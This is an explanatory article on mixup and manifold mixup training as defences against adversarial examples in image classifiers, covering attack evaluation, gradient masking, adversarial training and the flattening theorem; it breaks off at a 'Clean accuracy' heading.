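# Mixup and hidden-layer mixing as a defence against adversarial examples: theory, evidence and limits

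## Adversarial examples and how protection is measured

Mixup is a technique for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, on blends of their training examples. For instance, the network might receive a weighted average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph, with a label that splits its probability between the two classes in the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced the technique in *mixup* (2017). They found that it lowered error on ordinary test images and made networks harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. A later variant, manifold mixup, averages the network's intermediate values, called hidden representations, instead of the raw images, and its inventors reported a similar benefit. How much protection either method appears to give depends heavily on the test, and researchers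 in this field have a long record of using tests that are too weak.

### What an attacker exploits

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and computes a score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the top score. Most of the results below use the CIFAR-10 benchmark, which has ten classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

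The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$. The cross-entropy is close to zero when $p_y$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ falls towards 0. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The gradient with respect to the input can be computed in the same way, with the weights fixed, and gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value increases. An attacker uses this gradient to change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

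A small linear classifier shows why this works so well. Suppose it separates cats from dogs with a single score, $s = w \cdot x + b$, which multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values (on a scale from 0 to 1) by its own weight and adds up the results. A positive score means cat. Some weights are positive and some negative, with an average size of 0.05, and a certain photograph scores +3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of cat. An attacker then lowers every pixel value that has a positive weight by 0.03 and raises every one that has a negative weight by 0.03. Each change moves the score by only about 0.0015, but all 3,072 changes lower it, so it falls by 0.03 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.6, and the probability of cat drops to roughly 17%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.1.

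This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $n$ inputs, an average weight size of $m$ and a largest allowed change of $\epsilon$ per input, the score can shift by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. When they tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\epsilon = 0.25$. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits.

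Goodfellow and his co-authors also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. This claim is doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The linear example shows that coordinated changes across many dimensions are enough to produce adversarial examples, but it doesn't fully explain the ones that attackers find in deep networks.

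### Budgets and threat models

Defining "changed slightly" requires a way to measure the size of a change and a limit on that size, called the perturbation budget $\epsilon$. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the standard one for CIFAR-10, therefore lets an attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. (Some papers write the same budget as 0.031 or as $\epsilon = 8$.) A common ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one colour value by half its range, or all 3,072 by just over 2 levels each. Because the two measures allow different changes, accuracies under them are not comparable.

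A budget is an imperfect stand-in for "a person would still give this image the same label". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could succeed. Even a budget of 8/255 is slightly too generous. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would level off near 90%, because about a tenth of those images no longer fit their original labels.

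The budget is one part of a threat model, which also specifies the attacker's goal (any wrong answer, or a particular one) and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker lacks this information, and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model, without access to the target's gradients, and then tries them on the target. Transfer attacks often work, even between models with different architectures and training data.

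In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. They concede that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

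### Tests of increasing strength

Every attack discussed here searches within the budget for an input on which the network gives a wrong answer. Most do this by trying to make the loss large.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and his co-authors, takes a single step. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

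$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

For a linear classifier this is the worst possible change. For a deep network, whose gradient may point somewhere quite different a short distance away, it is a rough guess. Carlini and colleagues note that nobody designed FGSM as a strong test and that it should never be the only one. (Mixup resists FGSM much better than it resists stronger attacks.)

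Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point near the original image and takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each. If a step goes outside the budget, the attack moves the point back to the nearest point within it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack, while clean accuracy is the share it gets right with no attack. Mądry and colleagues put a single CIFAR-10 network through several tests at the 8/255 budget, and the spread is instructive:

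| Test on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| PGD (7 steps), transferred from an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD (7 steps), transferred from a second copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD (7 steps), white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD (20 steps), white-box | 45.8% |

Someone who ran only the first transfer attack would have concluded that the network was almost immune. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better search might find it. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose if the attack is weak. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is rarely practical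 for large networks.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a fixed set called AutoAttack to tighten the bound without relying on each researcher's skill. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the network's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One model had 89.48% accuracy under one of the PGD variants and 0% under the full set.

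For one model that classifies handwritten digits, the upper and lower bounds on accuracy under attack are nearly equal. AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%. This is about as precise as measurement gets in this field, and no bounds for CIFAR-10 are nearly this close at the usual perturbation budget.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool in 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, relies on it. However, AutoAttack's designers proposed it as a minimal test, and it is limited because it runs the same attacks on every defence. An adaptive attack is built for a particular defence after that defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences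 from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although the inventors of almost all of them had run adaptive tests themselves. The new attacks were generally simpler than the inventors' own. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a good AutoAttack score for a new kind of defence remains provisional.

### Gradient masking

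Many of these overestimates are due to gradient masking. FGSM and PGD use the input gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can defeat them by making that gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

Gradient masking can arise by accident. If a network is so confident that $p_y$ is almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model where this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made the attack work again.

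Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on some form of masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. They also list five warning signs, each of which is a result that should not occur if the attacks are working properly:

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack, which suggests that the longer search is getting stuck.
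- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not catch every case, but they are easy to check and sometimes appear in a defence's own published results. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training (explained below) and reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, which is the second sign on the list. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attack that replaced the unusable gradient with a smooth approximation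 reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best trains the network on adversarial examples made against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

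The inner part is an attack that finds the change $\delta$ within the budget which raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss at that worst point. In practice, PGD approximates the maximum.

The strength of the attack matters as much in training as in testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples and cut a digit classifier's error on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget learned to handle those particular examples but had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples worked much better. The two defences in Athalye's study that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, as were the most robust models in Croce and Hein's comparison. Any other defence, including mixup, therefore needs to be compared with adversarial training.

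Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one, and their best model also needed 300 million synthetic images. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary models have a clean accuracy of nearly 100%. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The network in the table above has a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The protection is fairly specific to the measure used in training, so a network trained against ℓ∞ changes gains only limited resistance to other kinds.

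### Fitting the training points, and fitting the space around them

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The goal is a low average loss over all the inputs the network might receive, but the training examples are only a sample of those. The formula constrains the network only at the training examples. A large network can reduce its training loss to zero by memorising them, and Zhang and colleagues blame this freedom for erratic behaviour just outside the training data, including adversarial examples.

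Vicinal risk minimisation, which Chapelle, Weston and colleagues set out in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaces each training point with a small cloud of points around it and minimises the average loss over the clouds. The simplest cloud is random Gaussian noise added to the input, with the label unchanged. For a linear model with squared error, the effect is easy to calculate. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, the average loss at a training point becomes

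$$(y - w \cdot x - b)^2 + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on large weights. Large weights are what the attacker of the linear cat classifier exploited, so one might hope that training on noisy copies would protect a network as well.

Training with random noise barely helps against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack, and the error rates under FGSM were 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, against 89.4% with no noise. Random noise almost never points in the direction that does the damage, so the network rarely trains on a hard case. Vicinal risk takes the average loss over the neighbourhood of each training point, whereas adversarial training takes the maximum, and in thousands of dimensions the two can be very different. Mixup also takes an average. Its neighbourhoods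 are unusual, since they stretch along straight lines from each training example towards others, often of a different class, but its objective does not include an attacker.

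## Mixing two training examples with a Beta-distributed weight

To make one mixup training example, Zhang and colleagues draw two examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$ at random from the training data, draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and average both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j.$$

Labels must be lists of numbers before they can be averaged. A one-hot label has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so with two classes a cat is (1, 0) and a dog is (0, 1). Suppose a tiny cat image has the pixel values (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), a dog image has (0.1, 0.6, 0.8), and the cat's weight is $\lambda = 0.7$. The first pixel of the mixture is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The full mixed image is (0.66, 0.32, 0.52), and its label is (0.7, 0.3). A label split between classes in this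 way is called a soft label.

The cross-entropy loss for a soft label is a weighted sum of the losses for the two original labels. In the example it is

$$-0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}},$$

which is lowest (about 0.61) when the network predicts exactly 70% cat and 30% dog. A prediction of 90% cat raises it to 0.76. On an unmixed cat photograph, more confidence in "cat" always lowers the loss, but on a mixture the loss rises once the confidence exceeds the cat's share.

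The training loop repeats five steps:

1. Take a minibatch, which is a small set of training examples (128 in the CIFAR-10 experiments), and pair it with a shuffled copy of itself.
2. Draw one mixing weight $\lambda$ for the whole minibatch from a Beta(α, α) distribution.
3. Average the two inputs in each pair, and average their labels with the same weight.
4. Run the network on the mixed inputs and compute the cross-entropy against the mixed labels.
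5. Update the network's weights to reduce this loss.

During training, the pairs and the weight change every time, so the network almost never receives the same mixture twice. Mixing pairs adds negligible computation. Zhang and colleagues also tried mixing three or more examples at once, which took more computation and brought no further gain. After training, the network classifies ordinary images with no mixing.

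### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a family of probability distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1. It has two parameters in general. Mixup sets both to the same value α, the mixing strength, which makes the distribution symmetric around 1/2. The probability density is then proportional to

$$[\lambda(1-\lambda)]^{\alpha-1}.$$

At α = 1 the exponent is zero and every weight is equally likely. Below 1 the density piles up at both ends, so most mixtures are one image with a faint trace of another. Above 1 it peaks in the middle. The general formulas on MathWorld reduce to a mean of 1/2 for every α and a variance of

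$$\frac{1}{4(2\alpha+1)}.$$

| α | Variance of λ | Chance that one example supplies less than 10% | Chance that both supply at least 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.179 | 67% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 41% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 5.6% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.012 | under 0.001% | 63% |

As α approaches 0, the variance of the weight approaches 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. In the limit, every mixture is an unaltered training example with its own label, so mixup becomes ordinary training. As α grows without limit, every training image approaches an equal blend of two images.

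### A neighbourhood that reaches other classes

Over all possible pairs, mixup minimises the average loss

$$R_{\text{mix}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{i,\,j,\,\lambda}\big[\, \ell(f(\tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}) \,\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{y}$ are the mixed input and label defined above, and the average runs over all $n^2$ ordered pairs of training examples and over the mixing weight.

This is a vicinal risk whose neighbourhoods are the straight lines between training examples, and the Beta distribution determines how far along each line the mixed points tend to lie. Ordinary augmentation, such as flipping or cropping, keeps the label, so the neighbourhood of a cat photograph contains only cats. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so about nine in ten random pairs combine examples from different classes. Most mixup examples therefore lie between classes, where ordinary augmentation supplies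 none.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing one ingredient at a time. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under each scheme, and the figures below are the best that each one reached across the settings they tried:

| Training scheme | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.18% |
| Mixed inputs, with the label of the closer example | 5.17% |
| Random noise added to the inputs | 5.04% |
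| Label smoothing | 5.02% |
| Mixed inputs, with the closer example's label smoothed | 4.98% |
| Mixup between near neighbours only | 4.98% |
| Mixup between random pairs | 4.24% |

Neither random noise, which changes only the input, nor label smoothing, which changes only the label, gained as much as 0.2 percentage points. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of the probability (5% to 20% here) from the correct class to all the classes equally, whatever the image. Mixing the inputs and smoothing the labels by a fixed amount did only slightly better. That scheme has both blended images and soft labels, but its labels don't change with the mixing weight. The small differences in the middle of the table may well be chance, since they come from a single dataset and network, but mixup's lead of 0.7 points over the next best scheme is much larger.

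CutMix and AugMix have names similar to mixup but work differently. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, so each pixel comes from only one of them, and sets the label by area. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the area. AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026) classes it as an augmentation that preserves the label, so it creates no link between classes.

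k-mixup changes only the pairing. Greenewald, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *k-Mixup Regularization for Deep Learning via Optimal Transport*, draw two sets of $k$ examples and match them one to one so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. They then mix each pair as usual. Ordinary mixup is the case $k = 1$. The closer partners raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 0.17 points, but they made large values of α much less harmful.

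### How α affects clean accuracy

The best α depends on the task. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy. Large values caused underfitting, meaning that the network fit even its training data poorly. With α = 0.2 and 200 passes through the data, a 50-layer network had an error of 22.1%, against 23.6% without mixing. On CIFAR-10, mixing with α = 1 cut the error of an 18-layer network from 5.6% to 4.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes, the same setting cut the network's error from 25.6% to 21.1%.

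Too large an α can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Manifold Mixup*, Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) trained an 18-layer network on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy was 55.52% without mixing and 56.47% with mixup at α = 0.2, but fell to 55.49% at α = 0.5, 52.65% at α = 1 and 44.18% at α = 2. On CIFAR-10, the same architecture's accuracy stayed between 96.68% and 96.84% as α went from 0.5 to 2.

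Greenewald and colleagues tried a much wider range of α on CIFAR-10 and averaged 20 runs for each value. Accuracy rose from 94.8% at α = 0.05 to 95.6% at α = 0.5 and α = 1, then fell to 94.1% at α = 100, where nearly every training image is close to an even blend of two images.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the difference between datasets depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. In their experiments, a larger α consistently raised the error on the original training images and narrowed the gap between training and test error. A network trained only on half-and-half blends could still fit the original CIFAR-10 images very closely, but on ImageNet the training error rose significantly. They conjectured that larger networks would tolerate stronger mixing, but said they had no good theory of where the best trade-off lies.

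Several results fit the conjecture. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks to recognise spoken commands, mixup at α = 0.2 raised the error of a small network from 10.3% to 11.3% but lowered that of a larger one from 4.6% to 3.4%. Bassam and colleagues trained four vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet with and without mixup at α = 0.8, using the same ordinary augmentation in both cases.

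| Vision transformer | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 77.94% | 76.22% |
| Second smallest | 79.43% | 78.64% |
| Second largest | 79.80% | 79.80% |
| Largest | 80.28% | 80.84% |

Longer training also helps. With a recipe that chooses at random between mixup and CutMix, the second-smallest transformer scored 0.6 points lower than with ordinary augmentation when trained for 110 passes through the data, but 0.6 points higher when trained for 320.

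*GradMix* (2025) found a similar split between datasets in networks that learn new classes in stages, using a mixup variant that mixes only selected pairs of classes. Raising α from 0.4 to 2 had little effect on four easier datasets but lowered accuracy on TinyImageNet from 40.5% to 37.2%.

Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 often use α = 1 or 2, which is far stronger mixing than most of the ImageNet networks above could use without losing clean accuracy. A robustness gain at those settings may therefore be unavailable on a harder task, or may come with lower clean accuracy.

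### How α affects memorisation

Zhang and colleagues hoped that mixup would also reduce memorisation, because memorising individual examples helps little when a network almost never receives the same input twice. They tested this by replacing some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, which a network can fit only by memorising them. With half of the labels randomised, ordinary training ended with an error of 0.64% on the false labels and 44.6% on the correctly labelled test images. With mixup at α = 32, the best of the four values they tried, the error on the false labels was 85.7%, close to the 90% expected from guessing, and the test error was 12.7%. Strong mixing can therefore be very useful when many labels are wrong, even though it would reduce accuracy on clean data.

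A more sensitive test finds that much memorisation survives mixup. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept the correct class labels and gave each training image a second, random label. They trained a small extra layer to predict the random label from the network's last hidden representation, without letting this training alter the rest of the network. The layer could therefore succeed only if the representation already contained details that identify individual images. They applied mixup to the images and both sets of labels, then measured the layer's accuracy on the unmixed training images. On CIFAR-100, a larger α lowered this accuracy, but substantial memorisation remained even at α = 10.

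The two findings are compatible, because a network may keep enough detail to tell its training images apart without using that detail to reproduce false labels. The decline that Becker and colleagues measured may also overstate mixup's effect, because the extra layer also had to learn from mixtures, which is harder.

Reducing memorisation probably wouldn't protect much against attacks either. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with a penalty on memorisation. A freshly trained extra layer could then recover only about 15% of the random labels, against roughly 70% without the penalty. Clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points, and accuracy under PGD with a very small budget of 1/255 rose by about the same amount, from 16.6% to 18.0%. If memorisation were a main cause of adversarial examples, removing so much of it should have helped far more.

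## Mixing hidden representations instead of inputs

Manifold mixup runs two examples through the network up to some layer, averages their hidden representations there, and trains the network to predict the average of their labels. Verma and colleagues reasoned that deeper layers capture higher-level features than pixels do, so averaging those features should be more meaningful than averaging the pixels of two images.

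The name refers to the idea that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible images. A straight line between two photographs quickly leaves that surface. *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012) had already argued that deeper layers tend to unfold the surface, so that a straight line between two hidden representations passes mostly through representations of plausible images.

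Verma and colleagues illustrated the potential gain with an idealised task. They trained a classifier to tell 1s from 7s using only digits rotated by at least 50 degrees in either direction, then tested it on digits rotated by at most 30 degrees. Accuracy was 63% without mixing and 66% with input mixing. It rose to 99% when they averaged the factors that generate each image, such as the angle, and generated new images from the averages. A real network has no access to the true factors, so the 99% figure shows what mixing could achieve in a perfect representation, and manifold mixup may achieve far less.

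Another reason to mix inside the network is that input mixing seems to leave the middle layers unconstrained. In *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, Chaudhry, Menon and colleagues (2022) compared each layer's output for an average of two images with the average of its outputs for the two originals. The smaller the difference, the more linear the network is up to that layer. Input mixing made the first and last layers more linear than ordinary training did, but made several middle layers less linear. The researchers used only 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images in their main experiment and did not test hidden-layer mixing.

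In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) traced mixed images through a vision transformer and concluded instead that input mixing already produced a pattern like that of manifold mixup in the earlier layers. Their evidence for this is a plot of mixtures from two pairs of images, so the measurements by Chaudhry and colleagues deserve more weight. The two groups also used different architectures, though.

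### The algorithm

Write $g_k$ for the part of the network from the input to layer $k$, and $f_k$ for the part from layer $k$ to the output. Each training step then has five parts:

1. Pick a layer $k$ at random from a set $S$ of eligible layers. The set may include layer 0, which is the input itself.
2. Run two minibatches through the network as far as layer $k$. In practice the second is a shuffled copy of the first.
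3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ from Beta(α, α), and use it to average the two hidden representations in each pair and their labels.
4. Run the mixed representations through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss against the mixed labels, and update the weights of all the layers, including those below layer $k$.

Over many steps, this minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,(x',y')}\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{k \in S}\; \ell\big(f_k(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')),\; \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'\big).$$

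If the input is the only eligible layer, this is ordinary mixup. Mixing at a deeper layer gives a different result because networks are not linear. For example, a unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise turns the inputs −1 and 3 into 0 and 3. The equal average of the inputs is 1, for which the unit outputs 1, but the average of the two outputs is 1.5.

Verma and colleagues draw one layer and one mixing weight for each minibatch. They tried drawing new ones for every example and found no difference in performance. They call the extra computation insignificant, but Greenewald and colleagues report that, in their experience, manifold mixup converges more slowly than input mixing and has more overhead.

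The averaging step needs only a list of numbers and a target, so it also works outside image classification. *Data-Efficient Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for Unimproved Roads* (2025) applies it to the features of individual points in 3D scans, with just 37 labelled scans for the target task. *AeroMELD* (2026) averages compressed descriptions of aerosol populations and, instead of class labels, numerical measurements.

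### Why the lower layers must learn too

In input mixing, every layer comes after the mixing point. Manifold mixup also has layers before the mixing point, and the fifth step sends gradients back through them. If those lower layers were fixed, the upper layers would have to fit mixtures of fixed hidden representations. Two different pairs of examples might produce nearly the same mixture with different soft labels, and only the lower layers could move the representations apart.

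Verma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by blocking the gradient at the mixing point, so that each update changed only the layers above it. An 18-layer network trained this way had a test error of 4.33%, compared with 4.83% without mixing, 3.82% with input mixing and 2.95% with full manifold mixup. Blocking the gradient removed about three quarters of manifold mixup's improvement over no mixing.

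They conclude that the method works by changing the layers on both sides of the mixing point. That is probably right, but some of the extra error in the experiment may come from undertrained lower layers. Their CIFAR-10 networks mixed at the input, after the first block of layers or after the second, each a third of the time. With gradients blocked, the first block learned from only about a third of the minibatches and the second from about two thirds.

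### The flattening theorem

Verma and colleagues also proved a theorem about the arrangement of hidden representations that makes mixing easy. It concerns an idealised network, with these assumptions:

- The training set is finite and has $d$ classes.
- Mixing always happens at the same layer, whose representations are lists of $D$ numbers.
- The layers below can send each training input to any point in that $D$-dimensional space.
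- The layers above can compute any function of the representation.
- The loss is zero whenever the prediction equals the label, even if the label is soft. (The theorem does not list this condition, but the proof uses it.)

By the theorem, the mixing loss can reach zero if $D \ge d-1$, and the layers above can achieve this with a linear map plus a constant, $f(h) = A^\top h + b$.

The proof builds such a solution. Send every training example of class $c$ to one point $h_c$, and look for a map that turns each $h_c$ into the one-hot label of its class. Put the points side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$. The requirement is then

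$$A^\top H + b\mathbf{1}^\top = I,$$

where $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix, whose columns are the one-hot labels, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $d$ ones. Set every entry of $b$ to $1/d$. The product $A^\top H$ must now equal $I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$. This matrix has rank $d-1$, meaning that its columns span $d-1$ dimensions, and $A^\top H$ can equal any matrix of that rank as long as $D$ is at least $d-1$. So a suitable $A$ and $H$ exist.

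It remains to check the mixtures. Because the two mixing weights add up to 1, the map sends an average of two points to the same average of their labels:

$$f(\lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j) = \lambda f(h_i) + (1-\lambda) f(h_j) = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

Every prediction equals its soft label, so the loss is zero.

A corollary covers wider layers. If $D$ is larger than $d-1$, a representation can move in $D-d+1$ independent directions without changing the output of the map. Examples of one class can differ from each other only in those directions. Each class therefore loses $d-1$ of the directions in which it could otherwise vary, which Verma and colleagues call flattening.

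With two classes and a one-dimensional layer, the corollary leaves each class zero dimensions, so each class is a single point. If all cats are at 0 and all dogs at 1, the representation is the predicted probability of dog. A mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog is at 0.3, the correct probability. With a two-dimensional layer, each class has one dimension. Cats can be anywhere with a first coordinate of 0, and dogs anywhere with a first coordinate of 1. Mixing a cat at (0, 5) with a dog at (1, −2) in the same proportions gives (0.3, 2.9). The first coordinate is the correct probability, and the second has no effect on the prediction.

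### How much flattening the theorem requires

The guaranteed reduction is small in a wide layer. With ten classes and 1,024 hidden units, the corollary leaves each class 1,015 dimensions. It removes most dimensions only in a narrow layer, for example leaving 3 out of 12. It therefore doesn't imply Verma and colleagues' claim that in larger layers most directions will be empty within each class.

A more basic problem is that the proof shows a flat arrangement is sufficient for zero loss, not that it is necessary. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a very flexible classifier trained with input mixing, the best possible prediction at each point is an average of the soft labels from all mixing lines that pass through the point's immediate neighbourhood. Labels can therefore conflict only where lines meet,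 and the same reasoning applies in a hidden layer. In three or more dimensions, lines between randomly placed points almost never meet exactly, so layers that can compute any function, as the theorem assumes, could fit every mixture perfectly without flattening.

Flattening is necessary if the map above the mixing point has to be linear, because all examples of a class must then give the same output. Real networks are not linear, but they can't easily change their prediction between two lines that pass very close together, so some pressure towards flat representations is plausible.

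Cross-entropy with a soft label cannot reach zero, which breaks the last assumption. Subtracting its unavoidable minimum repairs the proof for most layers, but not for the last hidden layer, because the linear map and softmax above it cannot compute arbitrary functions. Fisher and colleagues studied this layer in networks trained with input mixing. They found that the representations of mixed images were simple averages under squared error, as in the theorem, but that mixtures of different classes formed channels along the decision boundary under cross-entropy.

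Flat representations also do not necessarily resist attacks, because an attacker changes the input, and the lower layers may turn a tiny input change into a large change in the hidden layer.

### Evidence for flattening

Since the theorem does not settle what real networks do, the measurements matter more. Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and applied a singular value decomposition to the hidden representations of each class. This method finds perpendicular directions in a set of points and gives each one a singular value, which is larger the more the points extend in that direction. A flat class has a few large values and many small ones. The table gives their results for the first hidden layer. (Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training.)

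| Training method | Largest singular value | Sum of all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.73 | 78.67 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 |
| Input mixing | 33.46 | 66.89 |
| Hidden-layer mixing | 31.65 | 40.98 |

Hidden-layer mixing cut the sum of the smaller singular values by 48%, against 15% for input mixing and less for the other two methods. Shrinkage could explain much of this drop, because singular values fall when a representation shrinks as well as when it flattens. The largest value fell by 39% with hidden-layer mixing. If the others had fallen by the same proportion, their sum would have been about 48, not far above the actual 41.

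A second experiment largely rules out shrinkage as the explanation. Verma and colleagues put a narrow layer of 30 units after three wide ones and mixed only there. The largest singular value hardly changed (14.68 with ordinary training and 14.43 with mixing), while most of the others fell sharply. In a similar network with a 12-unit layer, they pooled all the classes and found no clear change in the singular values. The representations as a whole therefore kept their spread, and the reduction happened within each class. When they placed the narrow layer directly after the first hidden layer, the effect was weaker but still visible.

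These results are fairly convincing evidence of flattening in small networks on an easy dataset. Verma and colleagues did not report the same measurement for the larger image classifiers whose accuracy improved, so it is unclear how much flattening contributes to those gains.

### Clean accuracy

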